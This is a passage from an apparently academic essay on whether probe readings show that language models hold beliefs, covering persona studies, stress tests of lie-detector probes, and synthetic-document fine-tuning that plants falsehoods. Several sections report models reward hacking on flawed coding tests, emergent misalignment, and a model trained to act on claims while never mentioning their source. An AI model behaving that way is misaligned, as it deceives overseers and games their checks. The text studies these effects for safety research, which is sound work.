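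Information also falls short of knowledge if a model stores it but doesn't use it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies how models predict sequences from a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. In the small model OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered those probabilities well, but even replacing the entire activation at the chosen point did not change the model's predictions as it should have if the model used them. Since there was no sign that the model based its predictions on the probabilities, it would be odd to say that it knew them.

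Another kind of failure looks more like human forgetfulness. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models seldom take back a wrong answer, even when they have the knowledge needed to recognise the mistake. Probes suggested that models stood by answers they treated as correct at that moment and took back those they treated as incorrect, regardless of the facts. Steering a model's state towards "correct" or "incorrect" changed whether it took the answer back. Here the model can use the information in one setting but fails to use it in another. We would say that a person in that position knew the answer but didn't think of it, and that description is at least plausible for the model too.

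In the remaining case, a model reliably gives a correct answer until something disturbs it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and the model always said Marcelo Viana. When the prompt reported that six other AI agents had answered Jacob Palis, the model switched to Palis. Across all 995 questions, this sort of interference lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

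Xu and colleagues think that firmly held answers belong to a network of related ones. They score each answer by how often the model gets it right, multiplied by the geometric mean of how often it gets the neighbouring facts right. If it always names Viana but answers four related questions correctly 90%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, the score is

1.0 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2)^(1/4) = 0.6

In tests with simulated peers, this model's accuracy fell less on answers with higher scores. It fell by 17.6% on the top-scoring 35% of answers and by 28.8% on the bottom 35%.

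The model may have known the answers it gave up. Six independent sources that agree on a different answer are evidence, and a person who knew the right one might reasonably begin to doubt it. The model's answers to the neighbouring questions are better evidence of whether it knew, because a model that can name Viana but say nothing else about him may have memorised a string of words. Xu and colleagues also used prompts in which the other agents gave no wrong answers and only discussed true facts about the wrong person. A model that switches to Palis after reading about his career has no good reason to change its answer.

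## Whose belief a probe reads

When an actress playing an astronomer declares that the Sun circles the Earth, it is clear that the belief is her character's and not her own. A language model can also speak as an astronomer, but it is much less clear what would have the beliefs. The candidates include the model's weights, the individual conversation, the persona currently speaking and the default assistant.

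### Four candidates

The weights are an obvious candidate for the believer, because they are what a developer releases under a name such as Llama 3.3 70B, and whatever a model knows between conversations must be stored there. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises Chalmers's objections to this choice. A model defined by its weights is an abstract function that need not run anywhere. It doesn't change while someone talks to it, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs fits. Choosing a particular server instead doesn't help much, since one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and one server may handle many conversations at once.

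Chalmers thinks we talk to virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory, according to the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that one step of a conversation shares only the transcript and the weights with the next, which he thinks is too little to make a lasting individual.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over, because later tokens draw on results stored at every layer for earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information isn't in the transcript. When a Claude model had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model wrote the line's first word. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words but not the plan. Beckmann and Butlin therefore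 think that a change of model brings a new mind, whereas Chalmers would count one continuing individual.

They also take personas seriously as candidates. By a persona they mean a stable, recognisable pattern of dispositions that fits a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions as 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. In one of the models, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. The main direction was similar in all three models, with roles such as teacher and librarian at one end and ghost and demon at the other.

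Beckmann and Butlin then experimented on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B comes to speak as a conscious being. When they asked it who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. After they shifted the stored activations from its own earlier turns about 15% towards the assistant end, without changing the text, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. So something inside the model helps keep a persona going from one turn to the next. But a new persona can also draw on everything the conversation stored under the old one, which is harder to explain if the two are separate minds. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain, but whom people still count as one person. They leave open the choice between the conversation and the persona.

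The default assistant is also a persona, the one that post-training makes a model usually adopt. Researchers can find out what it says by asking it, which is a practical advantage.

### A gene whose effect depends on diet

A claim about what something carries can leave out the context the claim depends on, and genetics has a clear example. People with phenylketonuria have two faulty copies of a gene called *PAH*, which encodes an enzyme that converts the amino acid phenylalanine into another one. *Challenges in Clinicogenetic Correlations* explains that they develop severe intellectual disability on a normal diet, but have good health or mild impairment if they follow a fairly strict low-phenylalanine diet from early in life. *Untreated PKU patients without intellectual disability* reports that before hospitals screened newborns, 87.6% of untreated patients had an IQ below 40.

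The measure of causal specificity shows how much the diet matters. Suppose that half of a population has the faulty copies, everyone eats normally, and nobody with a working copy has an IQ below 40. If H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p, the gene's specificity for an IQ below 40 is

H(0.438) − ½ · H(0.876) ≈ 0.99 − 0.27 = 0.72 bits

If everyone followed the diet from birth and it prevented every such case, the figure would be 0. If everyone had the faulty copies and half followed the diet, the gene would carry 0 bits and the diet 0.72. The claim that "this gene carries intellectual disability" seemed to be about the gene alone only because nearly everyone ate the same food. The narrower claim that the faulty gene produces a faulty enzyme is true on either diet.

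Many truth probes also come from a single setting, such as plain statements with no character in the prompt. Researchers have to change the speaker to find out how much a probe's reading depends on who is speaking. Without that test, a reading that holds in the original setting may seem to reflect what the model itself believes.

### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black did this with 15 historical characters, some famous, such as Charles Darwin, and some generic. For each one, they assembled 120 falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

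They induced the characters in four ways. They gave the model a detailed prompt, put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in its context, fine-tuned it on 300 answers in character, or used Open Character Training. The last method first trains a model to answer in line with a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

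They trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also wrote false claims into the model's own turns, then challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and asked questions whose answers depended on the claims. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
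|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shift in the last row is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so the rows don't compare the same statements. The figure for Open Character Training also rises to 0.20 at a deeper layer. Still, the ordinary fine-tuned characters differ clearly from the rest. They identified themselves correctly in 98% of replies, but the probe's readings of their falsehoods hardly moved towards "true", and they often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character. Prompting produced the right identity every time, and the probe likewise read the character's falsehoods much like other falsehoods.

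Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate falsehoods the character would accept from ones he would reject. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The activations can therefore encode which falsehoods Darwin would have accepted without encoding them as true.

The researchers use "belief" as shorthand for probe readings and behaviour together. They don't claim that the models literally believe anything, or that the probes rule out coherence and likelihood as explanations. A statement's probe reading only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (correlation 0.21). The researchers also supplied the statements that the probes read, mostly in the user's turn, so the model was not asserting them of its own accord. Moving the statements to the model's turn made little difference, but the model still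 had not written them.

### Probes tested on flat-earthers and wizards

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on falsehoods that models produce themselves. The dataset contains 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would get the answer wrong. For example, the assistant says that the 1969 Moon landing was real, and a conspiracy theorist says that the government filmed it in Hollywood. Five of the characters were types of people who exist today, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five came from fictional worlds, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, and five held outdated scientific views, such as a phrenologist.

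Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. "Default answer" is a more neutral name, since the definition doesn't require the assistant to believe anything. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions where the assistant got the facts wrong. They count any answer that contradicts the default as a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing, because a false answer can mislead a user either way.

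In the original data, a probe could tell the label from the prompt alone, because every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's. A second version removes this cue by putting both answers after the character's prompt. A probe then has to pick out the true answer in a setting where the model would normally give the false one.

They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something a probe might be tracking instead:

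- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, with many earlier rounds answered wrongly. The model then gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one every time.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt explains that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The two replies are 42 and 13.
- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The two replies to "What is 7+6?" are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

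They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one. All were linear and differed mainly in their training data. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
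|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Similar statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
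| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes scored well when the prompts differed, but several scored much lower when both answers followed the character's prompt. The probe that uses "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. It scored 0.99 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, so inserting an answer the model wouldn't have given can't be the only reason for the drop.

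The compliance test was the most damaging. Every earlier probe scored below chance except the last, which got the persona-belief test exactly backwards. A probe that scores 0.03 nearly always ranks "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)". Such a probe could easily seem to read a flat-earther's beliefs, because when a model is prompted to play a flat-earther, "The Earth is flat" is what the character believes, what the prompt calls for and what the model is likely to say.

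Von Klinski and colleagues broke these links in the new probe's training data. They combined simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements with questions whose prompts demand the wrong answer. For example, a prompt orders the model to say "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, and they labelled "Yes" as the truthful reply. As they acknowledge, this training makes the probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests unsurprising. Its scores on the characters are more impressive, since the training data contained no flat-earthers or wizards.

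The new probe has weaknesses too. On Gemma 3 it scored 0.90 with the shared prompt, slightly below the 0.93 of the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies. It scored only 0.69 for the wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn so much about famous fictional worlds that facts about those worlds become entangled with facts about ours. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.17 on the characters, so there is probably another, unidentified confounder. The experiments also covered only single questions, with characters set up by a prompt.

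Whose view a probe reads depends partly on the labels used to train it. The new probe follows the default assistant because its labels matched that assistant's answers. Its success shows that the model's activations still contain enough information to recover the default answer while the model plays a flat-earther. A probe trained on the flat-earther's opinions might find a separate state for that character in the same activations, so the result doesn't rule one out.

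### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Characters can also emerge gradually. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the words "Yes" and "No" in answers to general questions. Half the idea was to find a direction that survives a simple reversal, so the training data included the same questions after a user had declared "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They then replayed whole conversations to the model and calculated a margin after each turn:

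margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the correct and incorrect answers to question q. The margin is negative when incorrect answers score higher overall.

In one conversation, the model's turns praise the spiritual power of chakras and end by describing the model as a god. By the end, the margin for questions about chakras had turned negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed about the same. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%, but was still 95% on the general questions. A conversation about the model's own consciousness had a similar effect, though the "correct" answers there are more open to dispute.

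Other results suggest that the probe's reading depended on the role the model was playing. When two language models argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung with the side the model was taking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed it. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change of belief as the explanation. The rapid swings support this, since the margin shifted when the speaker changed, without any new evidence.

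A bad probe could produce some of the same results. Training the probe on opposite day guards against one kind of reversal, but a long mystical conversation also makes mystical answers more likely as text. Schouten and colleagues found that even irrelevant text can change a truth probe's output. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe mostly tracked the default answer in the same Gemma 3 model, though only after short prompts. Running it on the chakra conversation would help show whether the default answer can still be recovered after a long drift.

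### A choice the model never states

If the conversation is the believer, it should be able to keep a belief that is settled but not written down. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this with a guessing game. A model received a list of ten numbers or things, secretly chose one, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that the question didn't affect the game.

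GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43% of turns when it was a number and 23% when it was a thing. Every model's reported choice changed at least once in nearly every game. The answers to the guesser could still be consistent, because "no" to "Does it have stripes?" fits both a polar bear and a panda. The choice stayed the same when the text stated it. Fine-tuning a smaller model to keep its choice stable reduced the changes from 37% of turns to 14%.

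These models are old, and Luo and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their activations. A model may never have chosen an item, and may just have produced one that fitted the conversation each time someone asked. That would still be a problem for the claim that the conversation had a definite hidden choice, but not for beliefs about capital cities, which a model can recover from its weights at any time. The "rabbit" example also shows that an unstated plan can last for at least a line of verse. How long a belief lasts in a conversation may therefore depend on whether it is in the weights, in the text or only in stored activations.

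### Changed belief, pretence or a bad probe

Suppose a model is playing a medieval physician, and a probe that normally gives a high reading for "Bleeding weakens a patient with a fever" now gives a low one. The model may have changed its belief, it may be pretending, or the probe may never have tracked belief.

A researcher can test the probe by telling the physician to say the opposite of what he thinks. The true answer is now the one that complies with the instruction, and a few examples would also make it the more likely answer, but the physician's opinion doesn't change. If the probe's reading for the true answer rises, the probe was tracking compliance or likelihood. If the reading stays low, the probe may be tracking the physician's opinion.

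To separate pretence from a changed belief, she could have the user interrupt the game, explain that a real friend has a fever, and ask what to do. The model should advise against bleeding if it was pretending, and keep recommending it if its belief had changed. Since a model might have learned to drop a role when it sees the word "real", she should also look for a state that kept tracking the default answer during the game, and remove it. If the model then recommends bleeding the friend but still answers unrelated questions normally, it was relying on that state for its sensible advice, which would be good evidence of pretence.

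The evidence favours different explanations in different cases. When Lu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it was a language model while it was playing an engineer, it said it was both. After they steered it away from the assistant persona, it said it wasn't a language model. The first reply looks like pretence. The second is at least closer to a changed belief, though the only evidence is what the model said. Prompted and lightly fine-tuned historical characters also look like pretence. Open Character Training and emergent misalignment come closer to changed belief, because they change the truth readings, the model's reasoning and its willingness to defend a claim. For most of the earlier lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested, the compliance results make a bad probe the most likely explanation.

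Pretence and changed belief both require one believer that was present before and during the game. If the believer is the set of weights, a prompt cannot have changed its stored beliefs, because the weights stayed the same. If it is the conversation, either could have happened. If it is the persona, neither has happened, because the physician always approved of bleeding and has replaced the assistant as the speaker. Fragmentation theories would also allow one believer to hold both views in different contexts. Further measurements of the same activations won't settle which account is right unless researchers first decide which believer they are describing.

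A claim about a model's beliefs therefore has to specify who or what holds the belief, and in what context. "Llama 3.3 70B believes that the Earth is round" leaves both unclear. A better-supported claim is that when Llama 3.3 70B is prompted to speak as a flat-earther, activations at one layer still distinguish the default assistant's answers from the flat-earther's. To get from this weaker claim to a literal one about belief, a researcher would also have to identify who believes that the Earth is round while the flat-earther is speaking, and show that the state plays the role of a belief for that believer.

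## What evidence would justify a literal reading

Probing and steering provide some of the evidence needed to show that a state has semantic content, but very little of the evidence needed to show that it is anyone's belief. Concepts from theories of belief and from the dispute over genes suggest nine tests that would provide more evidence.

### Nine tests

Five of the tests concern content. Once a signal has passed the controls on probing and steering, a researcher has to find a reader for it, meaning a part of the model that uses the signal. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) shows how this might work for facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. It traces their recall to attention and to a step in the final layers' feedforward networks, which process each token separately. Components like these are good candidates.

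*Layer of Truth* (2025) provides evidence about training history. It probed models at several points during training on confidently stated falsehoods and found that even slight exposure could produce a lasting shift in how they represented well-established facts. These results show which text changed a model's internal state, but not that training kept the state because it tracked the truth.

The last test of content requires a state that is wrong even though every part is working normally, like the state of a toad that snaps at a pellet. Teaching a model a falsehood is a convenient way to look for such a state. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

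The remaining four tests concern belief. Within each group, the table runs roughly from weaker to stronger evidence.

| Test | What a pass shows | Reading it supports | Rival that remains | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | | | | |
| The signal survives when truth comes apart from likely wording, compliance and the like | The probe does not depend on those confounds | Thin (correlation) | Another confound, or a signal that nothing uses | Von Klinski and colleagues, for three confounds |
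| Changes within the natural range control the verdict and not just a word | Later layers use the state | Thin (causal) | The state tracks common opinion | In part, Marks and Tegmark, who did not reverse the question |
| An identified component reads the state, and this helps only when the state is right | The model uses the state as a guide to how things are | Literal content, if the history fits | The component only selects a word | In part, the Othello-GPT studies and *Dynamic Weight Grafting* |
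| Training kept the state because it tracks the condition | The state has a standard of correctness | Literal content | The standard is what raters approve of | In part, *Layer of Truth* |
| The state is sometimes wrong while the mechanism works normally | The error is a misrepresentation and not a breakdown | Literal content | The state is right about something else, such as what the training text says | In part, Slocum and colleagues |
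| **Belief** | | | | |
| Good evidence changes the state and irrelevant text does not | The state responds to reasons | Literal belief | The state tracks which text is likely | Schouten and colleagues, who found that irrelevant text moved it too |
| Related claims change with it | The state belongs to a wider picture of the world | Literal belief | The model has memorised a set of sentences | Mendozza and Søgaard, and Dies and colleagues |
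| Higher stakes change the action but not the state | The model does not merely accept the claim | Literal belief | A fixed phrase that nothing changes | In part, Smolin and Wilder, from answers alone |
| A named believer keeps the state when the role or context changes | Whose belief it is | Literal belief, for that believer | Two believers share the same weights | In part, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* |

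No single test settles whether a literal reading is justified, but one test can often rule out a rival explanation that another leaves open. For instance, a stock phrase would easily pass the stakes test but fail the test of related claims.

### A planted falsehood

Researchers usually teach a model a falsehood through synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents set in a world where the claim is true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

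Suppose the resulting model outputs the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. It may believe this, it may have a learned reflex that produces "450°F" in response to words like "cake" and "oven" while the rest of what it has learned stays the same, or it may be pretending while still holding its old view. These three possibilities lead to different predictions.

| | Belief | Learned reflex | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
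| Indirect question, such as a bakery's budget for repairing ovens | Allows for hotter ovens | Ignores the temperature, or mentions it to no purpose | Allows for hotter ovens while the game lasts |
| Inference, such as whether a cake needs longer at 350°F | Draws it | Usually misses it | Draws it within the game |
| Challenge | Defends the claim but gives way to good evidence | Repeats or drops the claim whatever the argument | Drops it when told to say what is really true |
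| Probe reading | "True" for the claim and raised for its consequences | "True" for sentences like those in training | "True" for 350°F, if the probe tracks the default answer |

Slocum and colleagues implanted one false claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were egregious, like the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Others were subtle, like the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were false versions of events from shortly before or after the model's training data ended. For comparison, the researchers also put each claim in a prompt, choosing the most effective of 20 versions, and tried editing the weights directly. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous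 answers.

On indirect questions, the fine-tuned models mostly behaved as if they believed the false claims. The cake model used the wrong temperature in practical tasks, and the gravity model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Editing the weights directly mostly failed to produce this behavior. The fine-tuning documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, which is evidence that they weren't just responding to particular words.

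The variety of the documents mattered. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. So the same amount of training can produce something closer to a reflex or something closer to a belief, and we can't tell which from direct questions alone.

Even the successful models showed some signs of a reflex, mentioning the implanted subject more often than the original model did, sometimes where it was barely relevant. For example, a model with a false claim about the drug Relyvrio could bring the drug up in advice on careers in health policy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the topic of the training also leaves a recognisable mark on such models' activations. A probe might respond to that mark instead of to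 anything like belief. Adding web pages to the training data reduced the unwanted mentions, as did starting each synthetic document with a fixed label that the model wasn't trained to predict.

### Does the rest of the picture change?

If a model comes to believe a claim R, it should also become more confident of whatever R makes likelier. For a consequence D,

P(D) = P(D | R) · P(R) + P(D | not R) · P(not R)

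so if the two conditional probabilities stay the same,

change in P(D) = [P(D | R) − P(D | not R)] × change in P(R)

The online post *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports probe readings that allow this comparison. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the reading for the false cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47. If a typical consequence has a probability of 0.80 when the claim is true and 0.44 when it is false, its reading should rise by 0.36 × 0.38, or about 0.14. The average reading for 20 consequences fell by 0.02. Readings for plainly false statements rose by only 0.02 in the same model, so general drift in the probe doesn't explain the rise for the cake claim.

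A model with three billion parameters seemed to do better. Its reading for the claim rose by 0.53, and its readings for the consequences rose by 0.27. But the readings for unrelated statements moved too, and the total for the consequences and their negations went from 0.88 to 1.09, when it should be 1 on average. The larger model's best result came from a different falsehood, that the answers to sums depend on where you are. The reading for that claim rose by 0.54, while the readings for its consequences rose by 0.16 and those for their negations fell by 0.26.

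These models are small and the claims are egregious, so the results don't contradict what Slocum and colleagues found in a model with 70 billion parameters. They do show that a probe's truth score for an implanted claim can rise sharply while its scores for the claim's consequences stay the same, which is what we would expect from a reflex.

### Pressure and evidence

Slocum and colleagues told both the fine-tuned and the prompted models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also had Claude argue against each claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it unless it was egregious. When given longer to reason, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters changed its position during its reasoning in no more than 10% of cases, even when instructed to look for contradictions.

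This is good evidence against simple pretence. When the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on ordinary questions but much worse when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. A model told to stay in character under questioning might keep up the pretence for longer, so the comparison rules out only one kind of pretence.

Maintaining a claim through four turns of argument is weaker evidence for belief, because a believer should sometimes change their mind, and a reflex can also persist that long. A person who kept baking cakes at 450°F after seeing a dozen burnt ones would seem stubborn rather than well informed. A better test would vary the quality of the evidence and check whether good evidence changes the model's position more than bad evidence does.

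The training itself provides a test of this kind, and the models did badly on it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the egregious claims but had little effect on the others, although the models could easily identify the documents as false when asked. It also made little difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. A person who read 40,000 articles with that notice at the top would not normally be convinced by them.

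Telling the model to pretend that a claim was true did prevent the claim from taking hold. When the training conversations included this instruction, the model returned to the true answer once the instruction was removed. What it learned therefore depended on the role it was playing, but hardly at all on how reliable its sources were, so these models fail the evidence test when they acquire the claim. This doesn't rule out belief, because people can acquire beliefs badly too. *Layer of Truth* starts from the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes people more inclined to believe a falsehood.

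### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe they had trained on general knowledge. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe marked the false answer as true and the true answer as false. By this test, both fine-tuning and prompting succeeded for most claims outside the egregious group. Slocum and colleagues suggest in their summary that a high probe error rate means a model genuinely believes the implanted claim. That can't be right for the standard probe, because it also made these errors on prompted models, which often abandoned the claim when challenged.

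They also designed a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single eight-billion-parameter model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They then trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. If a probe misclassifies an implanted false claim as true, no single direction that works for the other subjects seems to expose it. The probes missed all the false claims about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about events shortly before it, but caught most of the rest.

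The model may still believe a claim that the probe flags. When the researchers examined one of these probes, they found that it relied on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have detected how the model learned a claim, much as you might remember hearing something from an excitable friend and still believe it.

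### Two follow-ups from 2026

In the original experiments, each new falsehood required its own training run. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe anything placed in a special field of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of falsehoods, with the relevant claim placed in that field before each document. Then they measured how often the model acted on new claims without mentioning the prompt as the source. The rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

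They also looked for signs of hidden disbelief with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. The original model's activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong" when the field contained a falsehood. The fine-tuned model's activations pointed towards such words no more for falsehoods than for truths. However, the fine-tuned model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models that were each trained on a single claim. It was also no more likely than the original model to assert a claim that was not in the prompt. The model may therefore have acquired the belief only if the believer is the conversation rather than the set of weights.

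Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on a claim without ever mentioning where it came from, even in its written reasoning. The rate rose again, but they acknowledge that the model may have learned only to avoid mentioning the prompt. Passing a test is much weaker evidence of what the test was meant to measure when the model has been trained to pass it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested how an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. The belief concerned reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score instead of doing the task. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, presumably because human writing associates cheating with other bad conduct. A model that thought reward hacking was acceptable should be less prone to this misalignment.

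They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to expose flaws. The model then endorsed this view when asked, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate, so it passed the same kinds of behavioural test as the cake model. Next they trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents made no difference, the probability that the four runs with them would all score higher than the other five is 1/126, or about 0.008.

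The documents had apparently made things worse, whereas a prompt calling reward hacking acceptable during the coding training largely prevented the problem. But documents that introduced a new association could influence later learning. After reading that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat started to reason that way. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than override one from pretraining.

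Their result is strong evidence that the implanted view had not replaced the old one. It is less clear that the result shows an absence of belief. They used one model and one set of problems, and the implanted claim was about what is acceptable, not a plain matter of fact. A person's beliefs affect what she concludes from experience, but adjusting weights is not drawing conclusions, and nothing guarantees that the outcome will reflect what the model believes.

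Implanted falsehoods also can't serve as known cases of belief for checking the other tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check whether an implant has worked by much the same methods they would use for any other belief. They do know how the falsehood was introduced, because they chose the training documents themselves.

### Which tests each theory needs

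On a behavioural theory such as Schwitzgebel's superficialism, behavioural tests are decisive, and a model could qualify as having beliefs without anyone probing its internals. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief require no internal representation of truth. Decision theorists can derive a person's degrees of belief from her preferences, and people understood one another's beliefs long before anyone could examine a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside models for the practical reason that models offer less behavioural evidence than people do and far better internal access. Friedman and Duede, who put behaviour first, compare the situation to neuroscience, where they think researchers can't understand the brain without studying behaviour.

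If beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, correct behaviour is not enough evidence of belief. The researcher also has to find a state, show that later components use it, and show that it produces the right inferences. On this view, the cake claim is a serious failure because the model's inferences from it didn't change. A model that gives all the right answers through a different internal process each time is also a serious failure, although it would pass on a behavioural theory.

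In teleosemantics, a state's history determines its content. Steering alone therefore cannot establish content, because an accidental copy of a trained model would respond identically without having been trained. The cake model's history is unusually well documented, but it supports two readings. If earlier training gave a truth direction the function of tracking the truth, the state is now wrong about cakes while the mechanism that reads it works normally, which is what the error test requires. But fine-tuning rewarded the model for predicting documents in which cakes bake at 450°F. If the most recent selection determines the function, the state is doing what training shaped it to do, and it is correct about the documents.

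Someone who defines a part's function by what it does now can ignore the history, but then needs another basis for the standard of correctness. If belief requires consciousness, a model could pass all nine tests without believing anything.

### Narrow claims and broad ones

The model with the false law of gravity used an inverse cube when it solved physics problems. When Slocum and colleagues showed it a text stating this law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model could identify the law as false. "When it solves physics problems as the default assistant, the model believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law" therefore fits the evidence much better than the same claim without the opening condition, which is too broad. A behavioural theory that allows for fragmented beliefs could accept the qualified claim as literally true.

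Claims about genes can be narrowed in the same way, from coding for a long arm to coding for a sequence of amino acids. In both cases, the narrower claim keeps the word's full meaning but applies it more narrowly. A thin reading instead keeps "the model believes" in every context but reduces what "believes" means.

A belief can't be arbitrarily narrow. If the model used the inverse cube only to answer one form of question, and drew no conclusions from it anywhere else, the restricted claim would describe a reflex. The cake model's belief about baking is much broader than that, since the model used the temperature in code, budgets and recipes. The stakes test would help to show how much further the belief extends. The model's estimate of the right temperature should be the same whether an error would ruin one cake or a factory's 10,000.

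## What honesty evaluations can claim

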